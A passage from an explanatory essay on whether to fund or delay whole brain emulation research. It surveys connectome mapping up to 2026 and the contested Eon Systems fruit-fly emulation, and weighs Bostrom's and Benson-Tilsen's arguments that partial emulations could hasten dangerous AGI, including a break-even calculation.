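# The safety case for delaying or not funding whole brain emulation research

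## What whole brain emulation is and how far research has got

Whole brain emulation, widely known as mind uploading, is the proposed copying of a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. The model should then behave as the brain's owner would have, over years as well as seconds. Nobody has done this for any animal, not even a worm with 302 neurons.

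*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) mentions several reasons to pursue whole brain emulation. It could provide basic insight into the brain and a faster way to test psychiatric and neurological treatments. There is also the hope that an AI built like a human mind would be easier to align, meaning that its goals would more readily match what people want. Other researchers think that nobody should fund the work, or that funding should wait. They fear chiefly that unfinished emulations, and the knowledge gained in building them, would speed up other kinds of AI. They also fear that finished emulations could arrive suddenly, concentrate power or suffer. Much of this dispute depends on which step of the work is hardest, which steps yield something an AI developer could use, and how far each step has got.

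### What counts as an emulation

The field still takes its vocabulary from *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote after a workshop at Oxford. They borrowed the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator is a program that lets one machine run as if it were another. In their usage, a simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior.

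They give the distinction a mathematical form. Suppose that a brain has a state x(t) at time t, that a rule f turns this state and the inputs I into the next state, and that a function g turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the brain if, starting in nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This standard is probably too strict, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the copy diverges from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the copy's errors stay smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that the copy does something the original might well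 have done.

A language model that imitates a person fails this test, however good the imitation is. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on somebody's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

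Designers of brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, borrow mechanisms from the brain without trying to emulate a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom counted "neuromorphic engineering based on partial results" among the benefits of emulation research. Critics now give the same prospect as their main reason for stopping that research.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and is one ingredient of an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap describes increasing levels of success. A parts list of the brain, a complete scan and a database that combines them all come before emulation. The next level is a model that produces brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of sleep, followed by one with the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species, and then one that keeps most of an individual's memories and skills. People usually mean this individual level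 when they speak of emulating someone. Sandberg and Bostrom add higher levels for consciousness and personal identity, but set them aside as too poorly understood. The argument over funding also involves work that falls short of emulating a whole person. A partial emulation is a program, or the knowledge needed to write one, that reproduces some of what makes a brain intelligent.

### From tissue to a running program

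The work begins with a dead brain, which technicians fix with chemicals, cut into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph slice by slice under an electron microscope. They need this resolution because the finest nerve fibres are only tens of nanometres across. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the data for a human brain at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Electron microscopy also reveals little about where particular molecules are. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve the synapses, the junctions between neurons, and it preserves labels on chosen proteins.

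Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the places where it has split one cell in two or merged two into one. Proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron, according to Schons in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025). Better software is quickly reducing this work. The cost per finished neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish work, though it is still often around $1,000 for rodents.

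The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. It mostly leaves open how strong each connection is, how quickly it acts, how much input makes the receiving cell fire, and how all of this changes with use. In the notation above, the scan gives part of the state x at a single moment, but not the rule f. Researchers must supply that rule, called the functional model, before a computer can run an emulation.

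Researchers cannot fill the gap by guessing. According to Schons, a detailed model of one neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable numbers, and quite different settings may fit the same recordings but give different predictions about everything else. Researchers therefore record neurons in living animals, and switch chosen neurons on or off with light to see what happens. This works best in small, transparent animals. For large brains, researchers hope to learn from small ones how structure predicts function, and then infer a large brain's function from a scan. Experiments on mouse cortex offer some encouragement, since they showed that the size of a synapse predicts its strength, but Schons describes the general approach as speculative and unproven.

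In the functional model, fast electrical signalling is easier to capture than plasticity, the lasting change in neurons and connections on which learning and memory depend. Neuroscientists have had workable equations for fast signalling for decades, the events last milliseconds, and a few seconds of recording are enough to show a model wrong. None of this is true of plasticity, which unfolds over hours, days and years. It involves the growth and loss of connections as well as changes in their strength, and it depends on chemical signals that current sensors hardly cover. Recordings typically last minutes to hours, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate is at least a hundred to a thousand times shorter than the lifespan of any animal they surveyed. A scan does not help much, because it contains the results of past learning but not the rule that produced them. Even a small error in the learning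 rule does cumulative damage, because the network keeps changing according to that rule.

A model with fast signalling but no long-term plasticity is a frozen emulation, which could react for a short time but could not learn. Zanichelli and colleagues would not call it an emulation, since their minimum standard includes "full dynamic plasticity, including growth and pruning of connections". Progress on modelling learning has been local. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a wiring map with other data to explain how a single circuit in the hindbrain learns to predict sensory signals. They call this the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far.

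The last stage is to run the model with a body and surroundings, simulated or robotic, because a brain without input soon stops behaving in any way comparable to the original. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that modelling the brain and some parts of the body will suffice.

### The state of the work in late 2026

Researchers have progressed much faster in mapping the brain's wiring than in learning how the brain functions. The neuron counts and recording shares in this table come mostly from Schons, and the mapping results from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Januszewski and Jain.

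| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Share of neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, for about ten individuals | About 50% | Simulated worms that crawl and approach chemicals, often inaccurately |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for both sexes | About 1% | Whole-brain model with very simple neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 or more | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | 70–80%, at about one frame per second | Circuits that link vision to swimming |
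| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | 1–2% | Patch of visual cortex with some 52,000 neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly without proofreading | Close to 0% | Coarse whole-brain model, 120 times slower than life |

Biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but forty years later there is still no convincing digital simulation of the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. That seems right, although a lack of money and organisation also played a part. OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, listed about 125 contributors after a decade and relied on data that other laboratories happened to collect.

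Researchers now have excellent wiring maps of the fruit fly. The FlyWire consortium published a female brain with 139,255 proofread neurons in October 2024. In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published a male's complete central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. This map has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest of its kind to date by number of neurons. Biologists can now compare both sexes and several individuals to see how much wiring varies from one fly to the next. Recordings of neural activity lag far behind, because neurons in parts of the fly's brain are packed too densely for microscopes to record them individually.

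The larval zebrafish may matter more because it is transparent, which lets researchers watch most of its brain at work and then map the same brain. *Fish1* (2025), a dataset from a seven-day-old larva, contains over 180,000 cell bodies and 30 million synapses. It also labels about 40,000 neurons by molecular type, which helps distinguish cells that excite their neighbours from cells that inhibit them. Google's team has since released a preliminary dataset with both activity and structure from a single fish. Learning a functional model would require data of this kind, which were extremely rare until recently.

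Researchers have mapped only small parts of mammalian brains. The best mouse map covers about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in a cubic millimetre, roughly 0.2 per cent of the brain, and current projects aim to map ten times that volume. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years for a whole mouse brain. The largest comparable human sample is less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully proofread only 104 of its neurons.

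The human entry in the last column needs caution because the model's wiring came from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual neurons, let alone synapses. Jianfeng Feng, a mathematician at Fudan University, and colleagues used a scan of Feng's own head to build a model with 86 billion neurons. Running on 14,012 graphics processors, it took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity, and its output correlated moderately with Feng's real brain scans. The run was a serious test of computing hardware, but the model hardly counts as a copy of Feng. Januszewski and Jain, whose team has helped to make several of the largest maps, write that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

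### The fruit fly of March 2026

In early March 2026, a video of a virtual fruit fly from Eon Systems, a brain emulation company, drew millions of views. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim of a complete emulation with over 125,000 neurons. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly.

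Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest. It describes combining components that other groups had mostly published already. The brain was an existing model, built from the FlyWire map, in which each neuron is a simple unit that adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold. The body was an existing physical model of a fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed signals between the two. Sugar on a virtual leg activated taste neurons, the brain model updated, and the activity of a few output neurons steered the body.

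Controllers that had learned to imitate real flies moved the legs, while the brain model determined roughly when the simulated fly would turn, speed up, groom or eat. A fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Eon used only a handful of them, and the team manually set how strongly each affected the body. The visual system was running, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely influenced the fly's behaviour. Learning, plasticity, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that these details strengthened neuroscientists' objections, and that some accused the company of gross misrepresentation.

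The Eon fly was not an emulation by the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, one of whom, Philip Shiu, built the underlying brain model and worked on the fly. The result is still useful as evidence to some extent. Shiu's earlier model, which had no body, had already reproduced parts of the feeding and grooming circuits from little more than the wiring and a guess at which synapses excite and which inhibit. A connectome therefore carries more functional information than one might think from the long failure to emulate the worm. How much more is unknown, and Eon itself warns against treating the result as proof that structure is enough.

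### Who does the work and who pays

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if related work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included. They hope to attract more people. Funding labelled as brain emulation is also scarce. The project page of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists the report's funders as a small venture firm, the Foresight Institute and Schons's own company.

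Much more money goes to the same techniques under other names. Schons estimates worldwide spending on basic neuroscience, excluding medical research, at about $8 billion over ten years. Mapping the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex cost about $100 million. FlyWire's funders included the US National Institutes of Health, the Wellcome Trust, an American intelligence research agency, Google and Amazon. *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, October 2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome, now wants to apply the method across biology. Hardly any of these funders set out to copy a person, so anyone who proposes to stop funding emulation has to say whether they would also stop this funding.

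### Whether emulation is possible at all

Whole brain emulation assumes that a brain can run as software. The most important assumption, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, is that somewhere between atoms and whole brains there is a level of detail below which the particulars don't matter. A programmer can similarly ignore the individual electrons in a chip. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. Most participants at their workshop expected the level to lie somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside parts of each cell.

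The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts, in *Everything and More* (2022), that this will be as convenient as it sounds. He starts with the fact that a connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other substances that alter how neurons behave. In the worm, these substances act on every neuron and every synapse. Drugs can bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations within minutes, probably without changing the wiring. If the mind can change while the connectome stays the same, the connectome does not determine what the mind is like.

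Mandelbaum sees two ways to respond. The first is to say that the mind is still a matter of functional organisation, but at a level below the neuron. A copy would then need far more data, and if the level turns out to be that of single molecules, making one would be hopeless as engineering. The second is to accept a biological theory of consciousness, on which experience requires the electrical and chemical machinery of a living brain, so no program would be conscious. Mandelbaum does not claim that this theory is true, only that it has not been ruled out, and argues that a copy without feelings might have no desires, hence no motives, and perhaps no beliefs. Such a copy could calculate, but nobody would know how to put it to work.

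The first half of this argument is persuasive against anyone who thinks a wiring diagram is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom did not think so, and the levels of detail favoured at their workshop already include ion channels and, at the finest level, neurotransmitter concentrations. Against their view, the argument suggests only that emulation would cost more and take longer. The inference that an emulation without feelings would also lack motives looks weaker. A person gets up and works because of physical causes in the brain, and a program that reproduced those causes, including neuromodulators, would behave the same way whether or not it felt anything. Anyone who rejects this would have to hold that consciousness affects behaviour in some way that no computation can reproduce, which is a much stronger claim than that software cannot feel. Mandelbaum's doubts also would not reassure someone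 who worries about partial emulations, because a learning rule taken from the brain could be useful to an AI developer even if no program ever amounted to a person.

### What restraint can mean

People who call for restraint in this field may want different things. The mildest request is that a funder not fund the research. A foundation can decide this by itself, and in a field of 500 people one donor's refusal may matter, but it binds nobody else, including companies that want the brain's algorithms for commercial AI.

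People who argue for delay accept that emulation may be worth having, but they want the work, or its riskiest steps, to wait until some condition is met, such as researchers being able to reliably align advanced AI. To defend this position, they need a view about the order in which technologies should arrive and some reason to believe that the condition will be met.

Selective funding means paying for some parts of whole brain emulation research but not others. For example, a donor might fund tissue preservation and scanning but not functional models of learning. This assumes that the stages can be kept separate, both in the laboratory and in how outsiders use the published results.

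Legal restrictions, up to a moratorium (an agreed halt to a kind of research or development), also bind people who disagree with them, so they need a much stronger case than turning down a grant application does. They also need a definition of the forbidden work, which is hard to write because a laboratory mapping a mouse brain to study Alzheimer's disease uses much the same microscopes and writes much the same software as one that hopes to copy a person someday.

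## The argument that unfinished emulations would speed up dangerous AI

The main argument against funding whole brain emulation is that what researchers learn along the way could speed up dangerous AI. A team that can copy part of a brain into software may have discovered something about how brains produce intelligence, and an AI company could use that discovery even if it had no interest in copying people. Critics fear that the company would then reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, before anyone knew how to control it. The argument applies even if finished emulations would be safe, and its best-known recent advocate thinks they would be wonderful.

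### Three inputs that emulation shares with AI

Some of the earliest discussion came from people who liked the idea of emulation. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in which the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer way into the age of AGI than the alternatives. Salamon leaned the same way in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. She was least certain whether anyone could make emulation arrive first.

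Salamon listed three inputs to emulation: computer hardware, brain imaging, and computational neuroscience, which researchers need to turn the images into a working model. She thought hardware progress was hard to influence. Engineers could automate imaging, and some had begun to. Computational neuroscience seemed the most likely bottleneck, so a donor who wanted emulation sooner could fund it. But "all three of these inputs also speed up brain-like AI", and Salamon left open whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more.

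The overlap is probably not equally serious for all three. Faster computers help every kind of AI, but emulation projects buy too few of them to affect the pace of chip-making. Emulation researchers most lack the functional model, which images do not supply, and a designer of brain-inspired AI would most like to have it too. If so, extra money would help AI most in the same field where Salamon thought it would help emulation most.

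The 80,000 Hours career profile *Whole brain emulation* describes how emulation research could unintentionally speed up dangerous AI. Even if emulation turns out to depend more on good scanners and fast computers than on deep knowledge of the brain, the scans and simulations could easily give neuroscientists new insights that AI developers could use.

A two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit concluded, as a best guess, that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the workshop's report, quotes this conclusion. The report admitted many shortcomings in how the organisers had collected opinions. The most important tiebreaker was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, which seemed worse. A reader asked whether the same reasoning would also count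 against speeding up ordinary AI, and was told that it would.

Another reader doubted that brain-inspired AI would come before whole brain emulation, arguing that an engineer with a simulated neuron is about as far from brain-inspired AI as an engineer with a transistor is from conventional AI. The reply was that evolution has already shaped neurons for building intelligence, that the brain shows how to connect them, and that researchers will be able to simulate its simpler subsystems before the whole. This is a good reason to expect partial simulations first, but a weaker reason to expect useful ones, since the simplest subsystems may have little to do with intelligence.

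### Why Bostrom thought brain-inspired AI less safe

Nick Bostrom co-wrote the 2008 roadmap that counted brain-inspired engineering among the benefits of emulation research, but by 2014 he regarded such engineering as a hazard. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) accepts that a very faithful emulation might keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality. But the technology would probably first allow a cruder emulation with a distorted, vaguely human mind. Even before that, efforts at emulation "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI".

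In his book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, he says it is fairly likely that AI would arrive before emulation even if emulation research went quickly, because developers could build "neuromorphic AIs based on partial emulations". The passage is quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reading notes.

Bostrom dislikes that outcome because developers who borrow mechanisms from the brain can succeed without understanding the principles of intelligence. He would prefer the first human-level AI to come from people who had worked out those principles mathematically, because they would have to know what they were doing. Ideally, they could prove theorems about how their system would behave as it grew more capable. He makes the same complaint about brute force, where developers use huge amounts of computing power in place of insight.

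He did not treat the point as decisive. Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 27*, lists the link with brain-inspired AI as one cost among several costs and benefits. In her summary, emulation looks more attractive to people who worry less about brain-inspired AI, or who doubt that humans can learn to control advanced AI unaided.

The comparison behind Bostrom's argument no longer fits AI development well. Companies built today's leading AI systems by training very large networks with enormous computing power, which is close to the brute force he warned against, and nobody can prove useful theorems about what those systems will do. The alternative to a brain-inspired AI is therefore already opaque, and it's hard to say which would be worse. The concern about speed remains, because a useful idea taken from the brain could bring AGI nearer even if the people using it didn't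 understand it.

### Benson-Tilsen's argument

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who has worked on AI alignment, made a much more detailed case in 2026, and speed is central to it. He thinks a true emulation of a human would be immensely valuable. Such a person could think quickly, improve their own mind and perhaps find a way to stop AGI from killing everyone. Even with the risk that power or self-modification would corrupt them, he thinks the gamble would probably be worth taking. He objects to the research that would have to come first. One can set out his reasoning as five premises:

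1. A true emulation of a human would contain powerful algorithms that existing AI lacks.
2. Researchers will make progress piece by piece, so partial emulations, or the knowledge needed to build them, will come well before a whole one.
3. AI developers can take these pieces, train them and scale them up, with no need to keep whatever made them human.
4. This would bring AGI sooner, which would raise the risk of human extinction.
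5. Any given research programme is much more likely to stall partway than to reach a true emulation.

If all five are true, a programme that makes serious progress will probably do harm and then fail to deliver the benefit that might have made up for it.

The first premise rests on the claim that a useful emulation has to be able to learn. Benson-Tilsen grants that researchers would keep some dangerous knowledge from spreading if they settled for a frozen emulation, one without long-term plasticity. But he guesses that a person who lasted only one minute would be about as useful as a language model. A more useful emulation would need the brain's ways of learning, which an AI company would also want.

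Benson-Tilsen supports the second premise by contrasting actual brain research with a project in which a team spends the first 95% of the work designing and building a scanner, with no brain data, and then receives all the data at once. Nothing rules this out, but brain research has not gone that way. Small brains are easier to study than large ones, some regions are easier to reach than others, and fast processes are easier to study than slow ones. The field has produced good maps but poor models of learning, which fits this pattern well. Benson-Tilsen also defines partial emulation broadly enough to include a highly accurate long-term model of a single neuron and the methods for making one.

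His third premise rests largely on a shortcut that emulation researchers may find hard to resist. When they cannot measure how part of the brain works, they can use machine learning to fill in that part, adjusting it until the whole emulation performs well. Finding something that works is far easier than finding what human brains do, so training would make the emulation more capable faster than it made it more like a person. The result might behave like its original for thirty seconds, then diverge as an artificial learning rule changed it in ways no human mind would change. The researchers would also have shown AI companies how to turn incomplete brain data into a more capable system.

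Reusable parts raise a similar problem. Emulation would become much easier if one good model of a neuron, or of a small column of cortex, could stand in for thousands of others. But AI engineers would also find a compact, general component the most convenient to use. Benson-Tilsen points to two well-funded potential users. Flourish, a company with about $500 million, aims to find the brain's core algorithm, and a group called Astera Neuro has similar plans and funding.

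The fifth premise follows partly from how much an emulation has to get right. To be safe, it must have the original person's decency as well as their intelligence, and Benson-Tilsen sees no reason why copying one would also copy the other. A copy with a few things missing could be intelligent but have badly damaged social instincts. He thinks attempts to model a single living cell are a better guide to the difficulty than, say, recovering a program from a hard drive that is very difficult to read.

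He sees a precedent in AI alignment research. He says researchers who avoided the ideas behind powerful AI learned too little to make it safe, while those who engaged with these ideas in public helped AI companies and did not solve alignment either. His impression is that neuroscience has not helped AI much, because it hasn't advanced far enough yet, and he does not base his argument on the history.

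Two parts of this argument are in tension. Benson-Tilsen argues that a true emulation is hard because removing certain cells, circuits or slow processes from a brain would often seriously damage the mind. But if intelligence depends on nearly all the parts working together, a handful of parts may be of little use. He again relies on machine learning, which could supply substitutes for whatever is missing. So the argument depends heavily on the claim that training can make up for missing pieces well enough to produce a capable AI but not a person. That is plausible, given how much training has achieved with networks that barely resemble brains, but nobody has run the experiments that would test it.

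### The curve and the break-even point

Benson-Tilsen draws the value of emulation research as a curve with a sharp bend near the end. At first, researchers know too little for their work to matter much to AI. Between roughly 5% and 95% of the technical problems solved, each advance gives AI developers more to use but does not yet provide an emulation that could help. The curve climbs steeply above zero only in the last stretch. The percentages express his view that a long harmful stretch comes before a short beneficial one, and are not probabilities or measurements.

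The position of the bend depends on how long an emulation must stay faithful before it is useful. A commenter on the essay proposed taking snapshots of a person that would behave accurately for a limited time. Many copies could work in a hierarchy, each delegating tasks to others and checking the results. The appeal is that we could trust the person's judgement of the work more than an AI's. Benson-Tilsen is quite sceptical that copies lasting two minutes, or even thirty, could achieve anything decisive this way. He finds five to ten hours just about plausible and thinks a month would probably be enough. The commenter thought there was more than a one-in-five chance that copies lasting six months could save the world within five years.

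If a few hours are enough, the benefits start earlier than the 95% figure suggests. Benson-Tilsen says he might be wrong because, among other reasons, a copy of the brain's electrical activity alone, with no learning, could be both useful and fairly easy to make. Another commenter thought the curve was too optimistic at its far end, because a few greatly enhanced emulations might treat everyone else badly.

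The decision to fund a programme then comes down to a comparison. Let p be the chance that the programme reaches a full emulation and B the net benefit if it does. Let q be the chance that it stalls after producing dangerous partial results and H the harm that these do. In the remaining cases it achieves too little to matter. The programme is worth funding only if

p × B > q × H

A successful programme also has to pass through the harmful stretch. If G is the good done by the finished emulation, then B = G − H, and the condition becomes

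G / H > (p + q) / p

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a programme has a 5% chance of full success, a 60% chance of stalling at a dangerous point and a 35% chance of achieving nothing important. Suppose also that partial results would raise the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Then G has to be more than 13 times H, so a finished emulation would have to lower the risk by more than 13 points for the programme to reduce it overall. The table keeps the 35% fixed and varies the other two chances.

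| Chance of full success | Chance of stalling partway | Reduction in risk needed for each point of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64% | 65 points |
| 5% | 60% | 13 points |
| 20% | 45% | 3.25 points |
| 50% | 15% | 1.3 points |

Whether the programme is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance of full success, for which Benson-Tilsen gives no figure. If the chance is 1%, even fairly small harm from partial results could outweigh the expected benefit of full success, but at 50% the programme could be worthwhile even if its partial results were seriously dangerous.

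General pessimism about AI favours the gamble on emulation. Participants in the 2011 workshop put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI built from scratch came first. Somebody who believes this has at most 14 percentage points to lose from a leak and as many as 86 to gain from a successful emulation. Benson-Tilsen is very pessimistic about what AGI would do, and he accepts that some strategic assumptions would justify a crash programme even if his whole argument were correct. But he also has hopes that do not involve emulation, such as a long delay in AI development and biological methods of making people more intelligent, and a leak would put those at risk too.

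The estimate of harm should also count only what the programme adds. Suppose, in the 5% example, there is a 90% chance that another laboratory would release the same knowledge at about the same time. The expected harm then falls to a tenth, and the finished emulation needs to lower the risk by only 1.3 points. Benson-Tilsen accepts that an emulation project could add little to the danger if Flourish or Astera Neuro had already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms but had not yet turned them into a deadly AI, and that a race to finish the emulation might then make sense.

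### Whether AI companies need the help

Some critics think the harm is negligible because AI companies are already advancing so quickly. One commenter argued that these companies will build superintelligence with or without neuroscience unless governments ban research towards AGI, in which case no company could exploit a leak.

Benson-Tilsen answers that more research would evade a ban than this argument implies. Governments can watch large data centres, but would find it hard to track people who work on theory or run small experiments. Each new algorithm they discover would make a long pause harder to sustain. Emulation research during the pause would produce such algorithms, so he regards it as AGI research.

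He also uses the objection to argue against the plan to use emulations for protection from AI. That plan assumes that an emulated human mind could do something important that the companies' systems could not. If it could, the project would at some stage have put a powerful new ability into a computer, where AI developers could access it. If the companies' systems already had every important ability, an emulation would have no decisive advantage.

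This is a strong reply to people who want emulation in order to outthink dangerous AI. It has less force against people who value emulations mainly for being trustworthy, because a trustworthy mind need not contain any algorithm that AI lacks, though it would have trouble restraining a far more capable AI. The reply barely applies to people who want emulation for other reasons. One commenter hopes it will someday revive people whose brains have been preserved. This commenter expects brain research to add very little to AI, because other approaches are moving so fast, and expects emulation mostly to come after the most serious changes brought by AI. This view doesn't need the first premise, because a revived patient doesn't have to be smarter than a machine.

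### What a mouse brain could give away

A sensible project would emulate a fly, then a mouse, then perhaps a small primate before attempting a human, and would test each copy against the living animal. One commenter thought this made the danger remote, because an emulated mouse would not become a runaway superintelligence however long it ran, and the same was probably true of animals up to a chimpanzee. Each test would also show whether the method worked, which alignment researchers usually cannot determine for their own methods.

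Benson-Tilsen worries that while an emulation project moved on from the mouse to the next animal, somebody else could take the mouse model, make its cortex many times larger and train it on tasks that no mouse has ever faced. If that failed, they could try again with the primate and then the chimpanzee. He finds it hard to believe that none of these models could become superhuman with enough scaling and training.

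The commenter replied that a superintelligence developed from a chimpanzee would probably be better disposed towards people than one developed from a language model. That may be true of a faithful emulation of a chimpanzee, but a company training it for performance would have no reason to preserve the animal's character. The commenter also doubted that a mouse model would bring in enough revenue to attract investors, which is a stronger objection. But Flourish's funding suggests that some investors will pay for brain algorithms well before there is a product.

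How much AI developers could learn from a mouse brain depends on whether intelligence comes mainly from one learning method repeated across the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain that mice have in a smaller, smoother form. If it does, a mouse brain already contains much of what produces intelligence, and scaling could matter a great deal. One critic who believes the cortex works largely this way still sees little extra danger in a complete map of a mouse brain, because tens of thousands of papers already describe the mouse cortex and a map records the animal at one moment without showing how it learns. This argument is reasonable and gives some reassurance about maps, though Benson-Tilsen himself regards their safety as uncertain. It doesn't extend to a working mouse emulation with realistic plasticity, which would contain a learning rule missing from the existing papers.

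### Copying without understanding

Researchers might be able to copy a brain without learning how it thinks. In *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Wiley (2019) reports on a workshop where Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, raised the fear that emulation research might reveal insights crucial to superintelligent AI. Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that it would not necessarily do so. In Wiley's explanation, an emulation might need only the low-level behaviour of neurons, while AI developers would benefit from knowing the algorithms that large networks of neurons carry out.

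A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay compared a perfect record of a brain to a language model. Developers can read every number inside a language model, but this has not produced a theory of intelligence, and the brain record might be just as uninformative.

The parallel supports Benson-Tilsen's argument at least as much as his critic's. Companies have made language models far more capable without that theory, by changing their size and training and keeping what worked. They could do the same with a piece of simulated cortex they did not understand. Anyone who knows how to copy a whole brain also knows how to copy a small part of one, and somebody else can experiment on that part. Bostrom's worry about success without understanding applies here too.

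The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle. Another commenter noted that even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating each transistor in the original machine. Brains would presumably be much harder to simulate, since even the coarse model built from Jianfeng Feng's brain scan ran far slower than a real brain. An AI company has no use for a component that does the same work as an ordinary network but needs vastly more computation.

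Emulation researchers would have the same problem, and they could hardly solve it without learning which details they can leave out. This would move them from a faithful but useless simulation towards a simpler account of what the brain computes, and most of the danger probably lies in that step. The route that Koene and Sandberg hoped for would then be safest while it was least practical. Benson-Tilsen likewise expects that a project that avoided all understanding would fail.

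It is unclear whether the simplified pieces would improve on what AI developers already have. A learning rule that suits living cells, with their slow signals and tight energy budget, may be a poor choice for computer chips. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that partial emulations could be much less usable than he thinks, and says he is nowhere near being an expert in neuroscience. Partial results will almost certainly come before a full emulation, but their value to an AI company is mostly a guess and looks like the weakest of his premises.

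### The price of bringing AGI forward

If the knowledge does leak and proves useful, Benson-Tilsen and the critic who defended brain maps still disagree about how much speeding-up of AGI is tolerable in exchange for progress on alignment. Benson-Tilsen believes that AGI would most likely wipe out humanity, so he puts a very high value on every additional year without it. The critic agrees that a project aimed at a true human emulation would probably be harmful, but thinks that a large enough gain in alignment could justify some speeding-up. The critic therefore wants funders to judge each proposal on its merits, even though many people have used such bargains to excuse bad work.

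Benson-Tilsen doubts that funders can tell good trade-offs from bad ones. He says that past grantmakers often could not, and compares them to used-car buyers who know that the lot probably has a good car but cannot identify it. The critic objected that this standard would rule out almost all published alignment research, including a paper Benson-Tilsen had helped write on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the paper failed the standard and said that, in hindsight, he and his colleagues probably should not have published it. His position is consistent but strict, and a funder who supports other kinds of technical AI safety research could not consistently apply it to emulation alone.

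The two also disagree about when AGI will arrive and how much it could be delayed. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is probably more than 20 years away, a view he says nobody shares. He also thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it considerably. As a rough example, he suggested that a 0.1% better chance of solving alignment within ten years would not justify cutting a 30-year pause to 28 years. The critic puts the chance that AGI is more than 20 years away at somewhat below half, and considers a long worldwide halt to basic AI research extremely unlikely.

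If AGI is only a few years away, emulation research has less time to speed it up. Emulation researchers would have to discover a useful brain algorithm, and an AI company would have to adopt it, within those few years. Someone who expects AGI that soon therefore has much less reason to fear unfinished emulations than Benson-Tilsen does.

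## How much brain research has contributed to AI

Unfinished emulations can bring AGI nearer only if AI developers can use something from brain research. The two fields have exchanged ideas since the 1940s, and many people regard the exchange as a success. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and colleagues wrote in 2023 that neuroscience "has long been an essential driver of progress" in AI. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a survey of both fields, calls the influence "undeniable". In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), Gershman disputes Zador's claim. He grants that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but argues that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

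The dispute is about a few inventions that almost every account mentions. In each case, a finding about the brain may have led to the invention, may only resemble it, or may have come later and made the invention look biologically inspired in hindsight.

### Five familiar inventions

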